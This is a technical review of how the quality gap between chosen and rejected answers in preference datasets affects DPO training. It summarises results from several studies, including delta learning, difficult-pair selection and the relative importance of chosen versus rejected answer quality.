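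Two answers can tie even when they differ in quality and the judge has partly detected the difference. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score before it outputs one. Suppose it gives one answer a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives another answer 55% and 45%. If it outputs the most likely score, both get a 5, although their expected scores are 4.90 and 4.55. *TrustJudge* (2025) proved that single scores can lose information in this way and that scores calculated from the whole distribution can recover it.

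Ties also become more common as the answers get closer in quality. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found this when models compared search results instead of chat answers. The models declared more ties when choosing between the best passages and merely acceptable ones, but every model was right more than 85% of the time when it picked a winner. The builders of a preference dataset usually have to turn a tie into a winner and a loser, which makes the label random.

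### Gaps measured in open datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, measured the gaps in several open datasets with the same reward model, FsfairX, which is built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The largest dataset, TuluDPO, has 272,898 pairs from more than seven earlier datasets, including UltraFeedback. ORPO is a mixture of 44,218 pairs, and its builder kept only pairs whose chosen answer scored high enough. HelpSteer has 10,681 prompts with answers rated by people, and the team used the mean ratings to form pairs.

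FsfairX scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs in each of TuluDPO, ORPO, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback (about 75% in UltraFeedback), and it reversed the order in most or all of the rest. The score gaps in TuluDPO, ORPO and UltraFeedback varied widely, with many large positive ones, while HelpSteer's clustered closer to zero. Djuhera and colleagues attribute some of the reversals to near-ties, noting that GPT-4 often gave the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback the same score.

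The paper plots the gaps without counting how many are close to zero, but FsfairX's disagreements with the UltraFeedback labels give a rough upper limit on how many labels are arbitrary. If FsfairX agreed with every meaningful label and half of the arbitrary ones, a 25% disagreement rate would mean that half of the labels were arbitrary. FsfairX surely makes mistakes on clear pairs too, so the true share should be lower.

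FsfairX was trained on data that included UltraFeedback, so the measured agreement on that dataset is probably too high. The team also tried a second reward model, Skywork, on TuluDPO and ORPO. The distributions had a similar shape, but the positive gaps were larger and the negative gaps were more strongly negative. The size of a gap therefore depends on the model that measures it, and a gap in reward-model units can't be read as points on GPT-4's scale.

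A fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer reversals. Its builder made most of the rejected answers by inserting bugs into working code, so the quality gap didn't depend on which generators were drawn. Some pairs still had small gaps because the two programs did the same thing and the chosen one just had more comments.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers weaker evidence that a mixed pool gives wide gaps. It compares the margins learned by reward models trained on several datasets. The model trained on UltraFeedback had substantially larger margins than the one trained on SHP, which ranks people's Reddit comments by votes. But both were tested on UltraFeedback prompts and answers, which gave the UltraFeedback model an advantage.

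## What the size of the quality gap does to training

Although the DPO loss leaves out the judge's scores, the quality gap still affects how the student learns. The gradient of the loss shows how. For one pair, a training step changes the student's weights in proportion to

β σ(−m) [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)],

where m is the implicit reward margin and ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that raises the log-probability of answer y fastest. The bracket gives the direction of the step, toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight, and it depends only on how far the student has already separated the two answers.

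| Implicit reward margin m | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.0025 |

Every margin starts at 0, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however wide its quality gap. The weights spread out only during training. The student separates an easy pair quickly, and once the margin reaches 4, that pair counts about a twenty-fifth as much as one still at 0.2. A pair that the student ranks against its label, with a margin of −2, counts 49 times as much as the easy one. Late in training, the largest weights fall on pairs the student still gets wrong, including some that are mislabeled.

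Easy pairs lose their influence on training sooner when β is larger. With β at 0.1, the value Tunstall and colleagues used to train Zephyr, the student reaches a margin of 4 by moving the two log-probabilities apart by 40. With β at 0.01, a common choice in later work, it has to move them apart by 400.

Pairs that start with equal weights can still differ in how useful they are. Suppose each label in a group of similar pairs is right with probability p. The right labels push the student one way and the wrong ones push it back, so the average push is 2p − 1 times what perfect labels would give. That is 90% of the full push when p is 0.95 and 10% when p is 0.55. Djuhera and colleagues similarly argue that the gradient has a strong signal when the labels are consistent and the chosen answer is clearly better. A wide gap should therefore help by making the label more reliable, even though the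 pair's weight shrinks sooner.

### Learning from two weaker models

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether a quality gap can improve a student when neither answer in the pair is better than what the student already writes. They hypothesized that for some such pairs, SFT on the chosen answer hurts the student or at best doesn't help, but preference training on the pair lifts the student above the chosen answer's level.

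The first test used a reduced UltraFeedback that excluded every generator with a Chatbot Arena rating above 1100, which removed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B. The highest-rated generator left was Vicuna-33B, at 1091. Both students had higher ratings, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at 1103 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 1176. The table shows the students' average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training on UltraFeedback-Weak | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
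|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

The larger student lost 7.8 points when trained on the chosen answers with SFT, but gained 0.6 points when DPO used the same chosen answers. Despite this small gain, its scores on coding and general reasoning fell slightly. UltraFeedback includes the questions from TruthfulQA, one of the eight benchmarks, but leaving that benchmark out barely changes the result. The larger student still gains 0.6 points, and the smaller one gains 1.0 instead of 1.2.

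In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced quality with the number of bold section headings, which a program can count. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer prompts with an exact number of headings, then trained the same model on those answers.

| Training | Headings in the chosen answer | Headings in the rejected answer | Headings the student then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
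| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings lowered the count, because the student usually writes six. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81. In the controls, shown in the last two rows, reversing the pairs nearly eliminated the headings and removing the gap left the count almost unchanged, so the increase came from the gap and not from DPO training in general.

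The student went past three headings to an excessive number, and in one example it put nearly every word in bold. Preference training had taught it to add headings but not when to stop. Learning to increase a difference without limit is welcome when the two answers differ in correctness, but a student can just as easily exaggerate a difference nobody meant to reward.

A third test used ordinary answers again. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen answers to 50,000 prompts, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones. By construction, no chosen answer was better than the larger model's own. DPO raised the larger model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The differences are small but in the expected directions.

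### Matching a dataset built with GPT-4o

Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference dataset from Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chat models. Tülu 3 draws answers to 271,000 prompts from a pool of 22 models, and GPT-4o scores them for about $10,000. The replacement used the same prompts and student model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but its answers came from only two small models, and no judge scored them. The larger model wrote every chosen answer, and the smaller one wrote every rejected answer. This design, called a fixed pair, did badly in some later tests by other teams.

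| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 dataset | – | 63.0 |

The best fixed pair matched the Tülu 3 data on average across 11 benchmarks, although its chosen answers were worse, with a mean GPT-4o score of 3.98 compared with 4.44. The 0.4-point lead is not meaningful in itself. The fixed pair's average of 63.4 comes from the best of five random seeds, and the Tülu 3 developers had also picked their best run.

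Qwen 2.5 3B was no stronger than the student on average, but it beat the student on seven of the 11 benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 and the student scored 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 could have come partly from imitating better solutions.

Other results are harder to explain by imitation. On IFEval, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0, well below the student's 71.3, but the student rose to 78.6 after training. The Llama pair is an even clearer case on GSM8K, where Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 and the student 76.0. SFT on Llama's answers lowered the student's score to 70.3, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.5.

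Always labeling the larger model's answer as better also worked with the fixed pair, even though many of the labels were doubtful. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. If GPT-4o was always right, the size-based labels gave about 61% of the average training signal of perfect labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from labeling by model size alone. Most of the difference came from AlpacaEval 2, where the student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote longer answers and the length correction lowered its score.

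The recipe also improved a second student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0. Training it on the preference dataset its developers built gave 54.8. Tülu-3-8B-SFT reached 62.4 when DPO was replaced with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model.

A single number can't describe a quality gap, because the gap can be positive in one respect and negative in another. Before training, Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 90.1 on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Training on the Qwen pair lowered that score to 74.7, and training on the Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suggest that the prompts account for part of the drop and the Qwen models for the rest. Qwen 2.5 3B was easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B version, scoring 57.6 against 71.1. The Qwen pair therefore had a positive gap in general quality and a negative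 one in jailbreak resistance, and the student may have learned from both.

### How wide the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues varied the gap by using all seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each of the 21 possible pairings, with the larger model's answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each Qwen model on a 1-to-5 scale.

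The student's average score rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points, then leveled off, so widening the gap further had little benefit. The Tülu 3 dataset fell on the same curve despite being built very differently. The mean scores of UltraFeedback's generators alone imply an average gap of 0.73 points, which would be wide enough if GPT-4 and GPT-4o use the scale in the same way. The 0.55 figure is a dataset average, so individual pairs with smaller gaps may still be useful.

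Two kinds of pairing did not fit the curve. Preferring Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers over the 0.5B model's helped less than the size of the gap predicted, probably because the 1.5B model is so much weaker than the student. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model left the student worse than before training. In those two runs, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does more damage when both answers are far better than the student's own, since training then makes good answers less likely.

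The team also compared the best DPO result for each chosen model with SFT on that model's answers. SFT helped only when the chosen model was stronger than the student, and it helped more as the chosen model improved. DPO produced most of its gains once the chosen model was about as good as the student. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model. That comparison is somewhat unfair to SFT, because Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o answers.

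These 21 pairings can't fully separate the effect of the gap from the effect of answer quality, because the narrowest gaps came from pairs of large models, whose rejected answers were also strong. Other studies attribute more of the improvement to the quality of the chosen answer.

### A proof in a simpler setting

Geng and colleagues also proved that a gap between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in logistic regression, a basic method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn from the standard bell curve. The correct label is 1 if the sum of those numbers, weighted by a true weight vector, is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. The student and the two teachers each have their own weight vector. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the true one, and equals 1 − arccos(a)/π, where a is the cosine of that angle. A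 cosine of 0.81 gives 80% accuracy, 0.59 gives 70% and 0.31 gives 60%.

For each input, the better teacher supplies the chosen label and the worse teacher the rejected one. The student learns only from inputs on which the teachers disagree, because the two parts of the loss cancel when the labels are the same. Averaged over all inputs, each step moves the student's vector in the direction

(better teacher's vector) − (worse teacher's vector),

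with both scaled to length 1. Each of these vectors is the sum of a correct part, which lies along the true vector, and an error part at right angles to it. The better teacher has the larger correct part. The subtraction therefore always leaves a push in the correct direction, even if both teachers are poor.

It leaves some error as well, and the theorem requires that this error not outweigh the correct push:

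κ = (a_c − a_r)(1 − a₀²) − a₀ ⟨e₀, e_c − e_r⟩ > 0.

Here a₀, a_c and a_r are the cosines for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher, and e₀, e_c and e_r are their error parts. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is positive when two vectors point in similar directions. The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student nears perfection. The second term measures how much the teachers' errors would reinforce the student's own. If κ is positive and d is large enough, the right number of training steps will very probably make the student more accurate.

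The second term is usually small when d is large, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs meet the condition.

The guaranteed improvement can be tiny, though. If none of the errors in this example overlap, stopping at the best possible point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%. Training also has to stop in time, because the student's vector keeps moving in the same direction. With unlimited training, its accuracy would end at about 57%, below both teachers.

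The proof leaves out several features of real preference training. Its loss lacks the weight that shrinks in DPO as the student learns to separate the labels, so the student's updates don't slow down. The result that most teacher pairs work assumes the teachers' errors are random, but language models trained on similar text may share many errors with the student. The theory also predicts that a wider gap always gives a larger improvement. With language models, the gains leveled off, and training on 72B responses preferred over 32B responses did harm even though the gap was positive. The theorem makes the general idea plausible, but a figure like 0.55 can't be derived from it.

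### Gaps between models and gaps within pairs

When the same two models write every pair of answers and differ widely in average quality, many pairs are still close in quality, and in some the supposedly weaker model wrote the better answer. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two gaps. The generator-level gap is the difference in ability between the models that write the chosen and rejected answers. The sample-level gap is the difference in quality between the two answers in one pair.

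They studied both on mathematical reasoning, with Nemotron-8B as the student and 16,500 problems. The 3-billion-parameter version of s1, a family of reasoning models, wrote every rejected solution. The chosen solutions came from six stronger models in turn. A judge, GPT-OSS-120b, scored each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including step coherence, which is whether each step follows from the one before.

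Widening the generator-level gap also widened the average sample-level gap. The average sample-level gap in step coherence was 0.96 points when s1-7B wrote the chosen solutions, 1.60 with s1-14B, 2.00 with s1-32B and 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. The other four qualities followed the same general pattern.

As the gap widened, the student's scores on science questions and programming rose steadily, but its math scores hardly changed, even though its training data was math. Lee and colleagues think the student was already too good at math to improve much. This explanation fits the results on MATH-500, a standard set of problems on which the student started at 91.2%. It fits less well with the results on the 2025 AIME, a hard high-school competition, where the student started at 50.8% and had plenty of room to improve.

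They attribute the gains in science and programming to the wider gaps, but s1-3B wrote all the rejected solutions, so the gap widened only when the chosen solutions were better. Either the wider gap or the better solutions could have helped. Before any of this training, Nemotron-49B scored 27.7% on the programming test and the student scored 12.1%.

The team next tested whether the pairs helped simply because one solution was correct and the other was not. Nemotron-4B wrote both solutions to each of 3,500 problems, and the team formed pairs with all four combinations of right and wrong answers. The student averaged about 71.1% on math before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterward. Preferring a correct solution to an incorrect one worked best, and preferring one incorrect solution to another worked worst. Even preferring an incorrect solution to a correct one gave a small improvement.

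On science questions, the pairs with an incorrect rejected solution did slightly better:

| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09% |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. Their experiment suggests that correctness has a modest effect, but it does not show that reasoning quality matters, because they sorted these pairs by correctness alone. When both solutions were correct or both were incorrect, the chosen one was not selected for better reasoning. They also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which by itself can produce a small gain over the starting model. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, by contrast, reversing the pairs made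 the student worse.

The last experiment used the sample-level gap to select data. From the pairs that prefer s1-32B's response to s1-3B's, Lee and colleagues took the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 with the largest gap in each quality. Training on 1,000 pairs raised scores by as much as 2 points on easier math and 2.3 on harder math. With 5,000 pairs, the student's harder-math score was within 0.65 points of the 60% it reached with all 16,500. Step coherence was the most reliable quality to select by, although it is hard to separate from some of the others. At 1,000 pairs, selecting for a coherent overall strategy instead would have picked 87% of the same pairs. The team didn't report results for random subsets of the same sizes, so the small subsets may have worked partly because DPO needs few pairs here, however they are chosen.

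### When difficult pairs do harm

In a fixed pair, pairs that are close in quality or mislabeled add noise that the rest of the data can outweigh. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some correctly labeled pairs are too difficult for a given student and make it worse.

The researchers define a pair's difficulty by how hard it is to learn, without using the judge's scores. They split a dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured each model's loss on the pairs in the other half. They repeated this for three random splits and counted the pairs with the highest average loss as the most difficult. Models of different sizes, trained on different samples, learned the pairs in much the same order, so difficulty is partly a property of the pair.

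Gao and colleagues then trained four students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the binarized UltraFeedback and on a smaller mixture from Argilla. When the pairs were sorted from easy to difficult, the students improved at first and then got worse. Across the four students, the difficult UltraFeedback pairs lowered the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4%. The reward model ArmoRM judged those comparisons. Training on only the easier half worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so leaving out the difficult pairs mattered more than the order.

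Larger students could use more of the data. On the Argilla mixture, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model did best with the easiest 64% of pairs, the 7-billion version with 71% and the 14-billion version with 81%.

Wrong labels could also explain the decline, since DPO gives large weights to mislabeled pairs. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs, which didn't prevent the decline. But reversing every label in a group reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the labels were wrong. The test therefore rules out that most of the labels were wrong, but a large minority could still have been. The team's examples include some wrong labels. In one of the most difficult pairs, the prompt asks a yes-or-no question about World Cup tickets, with "Yes" as the rejected answer and a gushing paragraph of advice as the chosen one.

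Pairs of medium difficulty often had correct labels but required skills a small model lacks, such as adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. Easy pairs don't necessarily teach anything useful either. In the three easiest, every rejected answer was written in the voice of an excitable child, so the student could pick the winner without understanding the question.

The benefit of dropping the difficult half also depends on how one measures it. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, using the difficulty measurements that Gao's team had released. The table shows both teams' results on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback.

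| Team and measure | DPO on all pairs | DPO on the easier half |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, raw win rate | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Gao and colleagues, corrected for length | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Pang and colleagues, raw win rate | 16.8% | 30.4% |
| Pang and colleagues, corrected for length | 9.4% | 8.9% |

Pang's team used a newer judge, GPT-4.1, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. Both show a large rise in the raw win rate, but in the second set the length correction removed all of it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer answers, which may account for much of the gain.

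Dropping difficult pairs can also lower math scores. Mistral-7B scored 40.7% on GSM8K after SFT, 30.4% after DPO on all of UltraFeedback and 14.5% after DPO on the easier half. With the easiest 60%, it scored 28.6%. Gao and colleagues say the score fell because math problems are common among the difficult pairs and because the model often gave correct answers in a conversational form that the test's scoring program didn't accept. The score of Gemma-2-9B, a larger student, barely fell.

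### Narrow gaps and difficult pairs

A pair can be difficult without being a near-tie. The sum with a 15-digit number pairs a right answer with a wrong one, and a competent judge would score them far apart, but a small student may be unable to tell which is which. Gao and colleagues compared their measure of difficulty with GPT-4's ratings and found that the rating gaps of easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily. Pang and colleagues made the same comparison and reported a clear correlation. A real but loose relationship would fit both findings, in which case a gap filter would catch only some of the difficult pairs.

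Pang and colleagues also tested the effect of the gap directly. They divided UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the difference between the judge's scores for the two responses, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Training on the widest gaps produced the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rates, and training on the narrowest produced the lowest. The model also learned to separate the wide-gap pairs faster and by larger margins.

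They then tried no gap at all, using 2,000 pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers had identical scores. In one set both answers scored high, and in the other both scored low.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| DPO on tied high-scoring pairs | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| DPO on tied low-scoring pairs | 2.9% | 3.3% |

Training on tied pairs slightly lowered one student's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly raised the other's. It made little difference whether the tied answers were good or bad. After DPO on the full dataset, Llama's win rate was 9.4% and Mistral's was 5.1%. With win rates this low, the changes from tied pairs could be mostly noise.

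A model may still benefit from training on the chosen answer in a narrow-gap pair, even if the comparison is not useful. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on the wider-gap pairs, then SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with the narrowest gaps. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-corrected win rate from 9.4% to 14.4% and did better than discarding the narrow-gap pairs. But the score on Arena-Hard, another chat test judged by a model, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%.

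Extending SFT to all pairs with a gap below 1 point lowered the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 6.5%. Raising the limit to 1.5 points, so that SFT replaced DPO on about half of the dataset, lowered the win rate to 3.8%, about where the student had started.

Some developers now set a minimum quality gap when they build a dataset. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of Japanese models, describes drawing four answers per prompt from the student and pairing the best with the worst. In the helpfulness data, the developers kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and the worst scored at least 2 points lower. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. These rules remove a prompt if its four answers are all similarly good or all bad, so the student trains mainly on prompts it answers well only some of the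 time.

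## Whether the chosen or the rejected answer matters more

A quality gap can widen because the chosen answer gets better or because the rejected answer gets worse. A pair scored 5 and 3 has the same gap as a pair scored 3 and 1, but the student may not learn the same amount from both. If the quality of the chosen answer matters most, a dataset's builders should spend their money on strong generators for the response pool, but if the gap matters most, cheap, weak generators may be enough.

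### An early test with groups of generators

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared strong and weak generators using the three groups they had sorted UltraFeedback's pool into. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a chat model built on Llama 2, with DPO on each group's pairs and averaged its scores over six kinds of skill, including factual knowledge and safety.

| Generators | Pairs | Instruction following | Overall average |
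|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Strong group | 10,000 | 47.6 | 57.3 |
| Middle group | 10,000 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Weak group | 10,000 | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| All 17 | 60,908 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The three groups finished within a point of one another, with the strong group last. Ivison and colleagues inferred that GPT-4's choice of winner mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers. But the strong group supplied better chosen answers, and its generators also had similar mean scores, which tends to narrow the gap between chosen and rejected answers. A gain from better chosen answers could have canceled a loss from narrower gaps.

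The full set's score of 61.0 is weak evidence for mixing generators, because that set has six times as many pairs. The team also trained on sets that used answers from the whole pool but prompts from only one source. With about 10,000 pairs, the average was 58.1 for Evol-Instruct prompts and 58.6 for UltraChat prompts. At equal size, the mixed pool did about as well as the middle group or slightly better.

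### The case for chosen quality

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answers limits what the student can learn. They argue that contrast between the chosen and rejected answers helps mainly because the methods that increase it also improve the chosen answers.

Their argument starts from the student that DPO would produce with unlimited data and training. Suppose that, for a prompt x, the chosen answers come from a distribution π⁺ and the rejected answers come independently from another distribution, π⁻. Given two answers a and b from one pair, the odds that a is the chosen one are

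π⁺(a|x) π⁻(b|x) / [π⁺(b|x) π⁻(a|x)].

The DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) equals the true probability that a is the chosen answer, so the margin m must equal the logarithm of these odds. Writing out m and separating the terms for a and b gives the ideal student:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × [π⁺(y|x) / π⁻(y|x)]^(1/β).

Pan and colleagues reach the same formula by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. Under it, the ideal student produces an answer more often than the reference model does if that answer makes up a larger share of the chosen answers than of the rejected ones.

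The formula suggests why the rejected answers may matter less. If the chosen answers are almost never rude or off-topic, the ratio is close to zero for both faults, so it makes little difference whether the rejected answers are mostly rude or mostly off-topic. The quality of the chosen answers, by contrast, seems to limit how good the student can become. When β is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected answers, π₀ and π⁻ cancel, and the ideal student writes exactly like the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues also prove that a training step does not change the probability of an excellent answer that never appears in the data.

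Both parts of the ceiling argument are weaker in practice. The team trained with β at 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose the reference model writes good answers 20% of the time, middling ones 50% and bad ones 30%, while the chosen answers are 60% good, 35% middling and 5% bad. If the rejected answers come from the reference model, the ideal student at β = 1 matches the chosen answers' 60–35–5 split. At β = 0.1 it writes good answers almost every time, so its answers are much better on average than the chosen ones. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the formula doesn't rule out a student that beats the chosen answers' average.

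The proof about missing answers treats each answer's probability as independent of the others. In a real network, all answers depend on the same weights, so training on some changes the probability of others. This is how Geng and colleagues' student model came to write 81 headings after training on examples with at most three.

Pan and colleagues also analyze training in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the student keeps writing new rejected ones. When β is small, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the downward push on the student's own answers averages out to zero, because each answer is pushed down as often as the student writes it and the probabilities must still add up to 1. The training is then approximately SFT on the chosen answers, with a mild pull toward the reference model. In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval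 2 win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen answers. On Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by people, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%.

### Changing one answer at a time

For their main experiment, Pan and colleagues used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the student model in most of Geng's experiments. They gathered answers to 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with the Skywork reward model, and kept five per prompt, ranked from best to worst. They then trained the student on different combinations of these answers. Before this training, the student's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

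| Chosen | Rejected | Mean reward of chosen answers | Mean gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2% |
| Best | High | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8% |

Lowering the rejected answer from high to worst widened the reward gap by 5.32 points and added 2.9 points to the win rate. Raising the chosen answer from low to best widened the gap by 3.97 points but added 10.7 points to the win rate. Per point of reward, improving the chosen answer raised the win rate about five times as much. The best-over-high pairs also beat the high-over-worst pairs, which had more than twice the reward gap.

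The effect was much smaller on some other tests. As the chosen answer improved from low to best, accuracy rose unevenly on GSM8K and IFEval, by 1.1 and 0.9 points. It rose by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Pan and colleagues describe a climb on every benchmark, which their figures only loosely support.

They also built sets that varied in both the size of the gap and the quality of the chosen answers. With the gap near 3.5, better chosen answers raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With the gap near 1.4, they raised it from 21.3% to 28.4%. Because the gap stayed about the same, the rejected answers had to improve too, so these gains may not come from the chosen answers alone. In a cleaner test, they kept the chosen answers and swapped only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points to the win rate, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8.

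The student also gained more from training on its own answers when the chosen answers were strong. When the team rebuilt 10% of the pairs so that each included an answer from the student, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with strong chosen answers, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with weak ones.

### Best against worst and best against random

Another test compares two common pairing rules, best against worst and best against random. Both use the same chosen answer, so any difference in the result must come from the rejected one. *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules using a student based on Llama-2-7B. The student wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scored them.

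Pan and colleagues cite this comparison as showing similar results for the two rules, but Khaki and colleagues report that best against worst consistently beat every other method except their own, which trains on all pairs with a gap above a threshold. Best against random didn't improve on the SFT model on MT-Bench. They suggest that a random draw sometimes picks a high-quality answer as the rejected one, which makes training noisy. Pan's own results also mildly favor the worst rejected answers, which gave the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate on both UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2.

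### Why the lowest of many answers fails

Xiao and colleagues found that generating more candidate answers can stop helping when the lowest-scoring one is used as the rejected answer. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer UltraFeedback prompts and paired the highest-reward answer with the lowest. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with five answers per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. If contrast helped mainly through better chosen answers, the win rate should have kept rising, because the best of many answers is better than the best of a few.

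To find better pairs, they fitted a normal curve to the rewards of 200 answers per prompt and selected the lowest, the highest, and the five closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairs and trained four students on each dataset, two based on Llama-3-8B and two on Mistral-7B. The best result usually came from choosing the answer two standard deviations above the mean and rejecting the one two below it. This gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than training on the best and worst of five answers.

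They repeated part of the experiment with 400 answers per prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 23.8%.

| Rejected answer | Highest reward chosen | Two standard deviations above the mean chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Two above | 28.4% | – |

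With the highest-reward answer always chosen, the win rate ranged from 28.4% to 49.1% depending on the rejected answer, a far larger effect than Pan and colleagues found. But the win rate barely changed when the rejected answer's reward was between the mean and two standard deviations below it, so an experiment confined to that range would show that the rejected answer hardly matters.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results of using the lowest-scored answer as the rejected one to overfitting. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored answers gave the lowest training loss but not the best student. They also argue theoretically that the gap between the highest and lowest of n rewards grows roughly as 2s√(2 log n), where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. When the gap is large enough, the loss is nearly flat and the student has little left to learn. This argument is incomplete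 because it puts the reward model's scores into a loss that contains only the student's log-probabilities. It holds if the student learns to separate the answers in these pairs early, as it generally does with easy pairs.

The content of the worst answers could also matter. The lowest-ranked of 400 answers may be degenerate, such as one that repeats a phrase until it reaches the length limit. A student can learn to avoid such answers without learning what makes one normal answer better than another. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that better instructions produce more strong candidates and fewer degenerate ones that could become the rejected answers in overly easy pairs.

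This risk is smaller with few candidates, since the lowest-scoring of four answers is, on average, only about one standard deviation below the mean. Developers still pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, as *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* shows.

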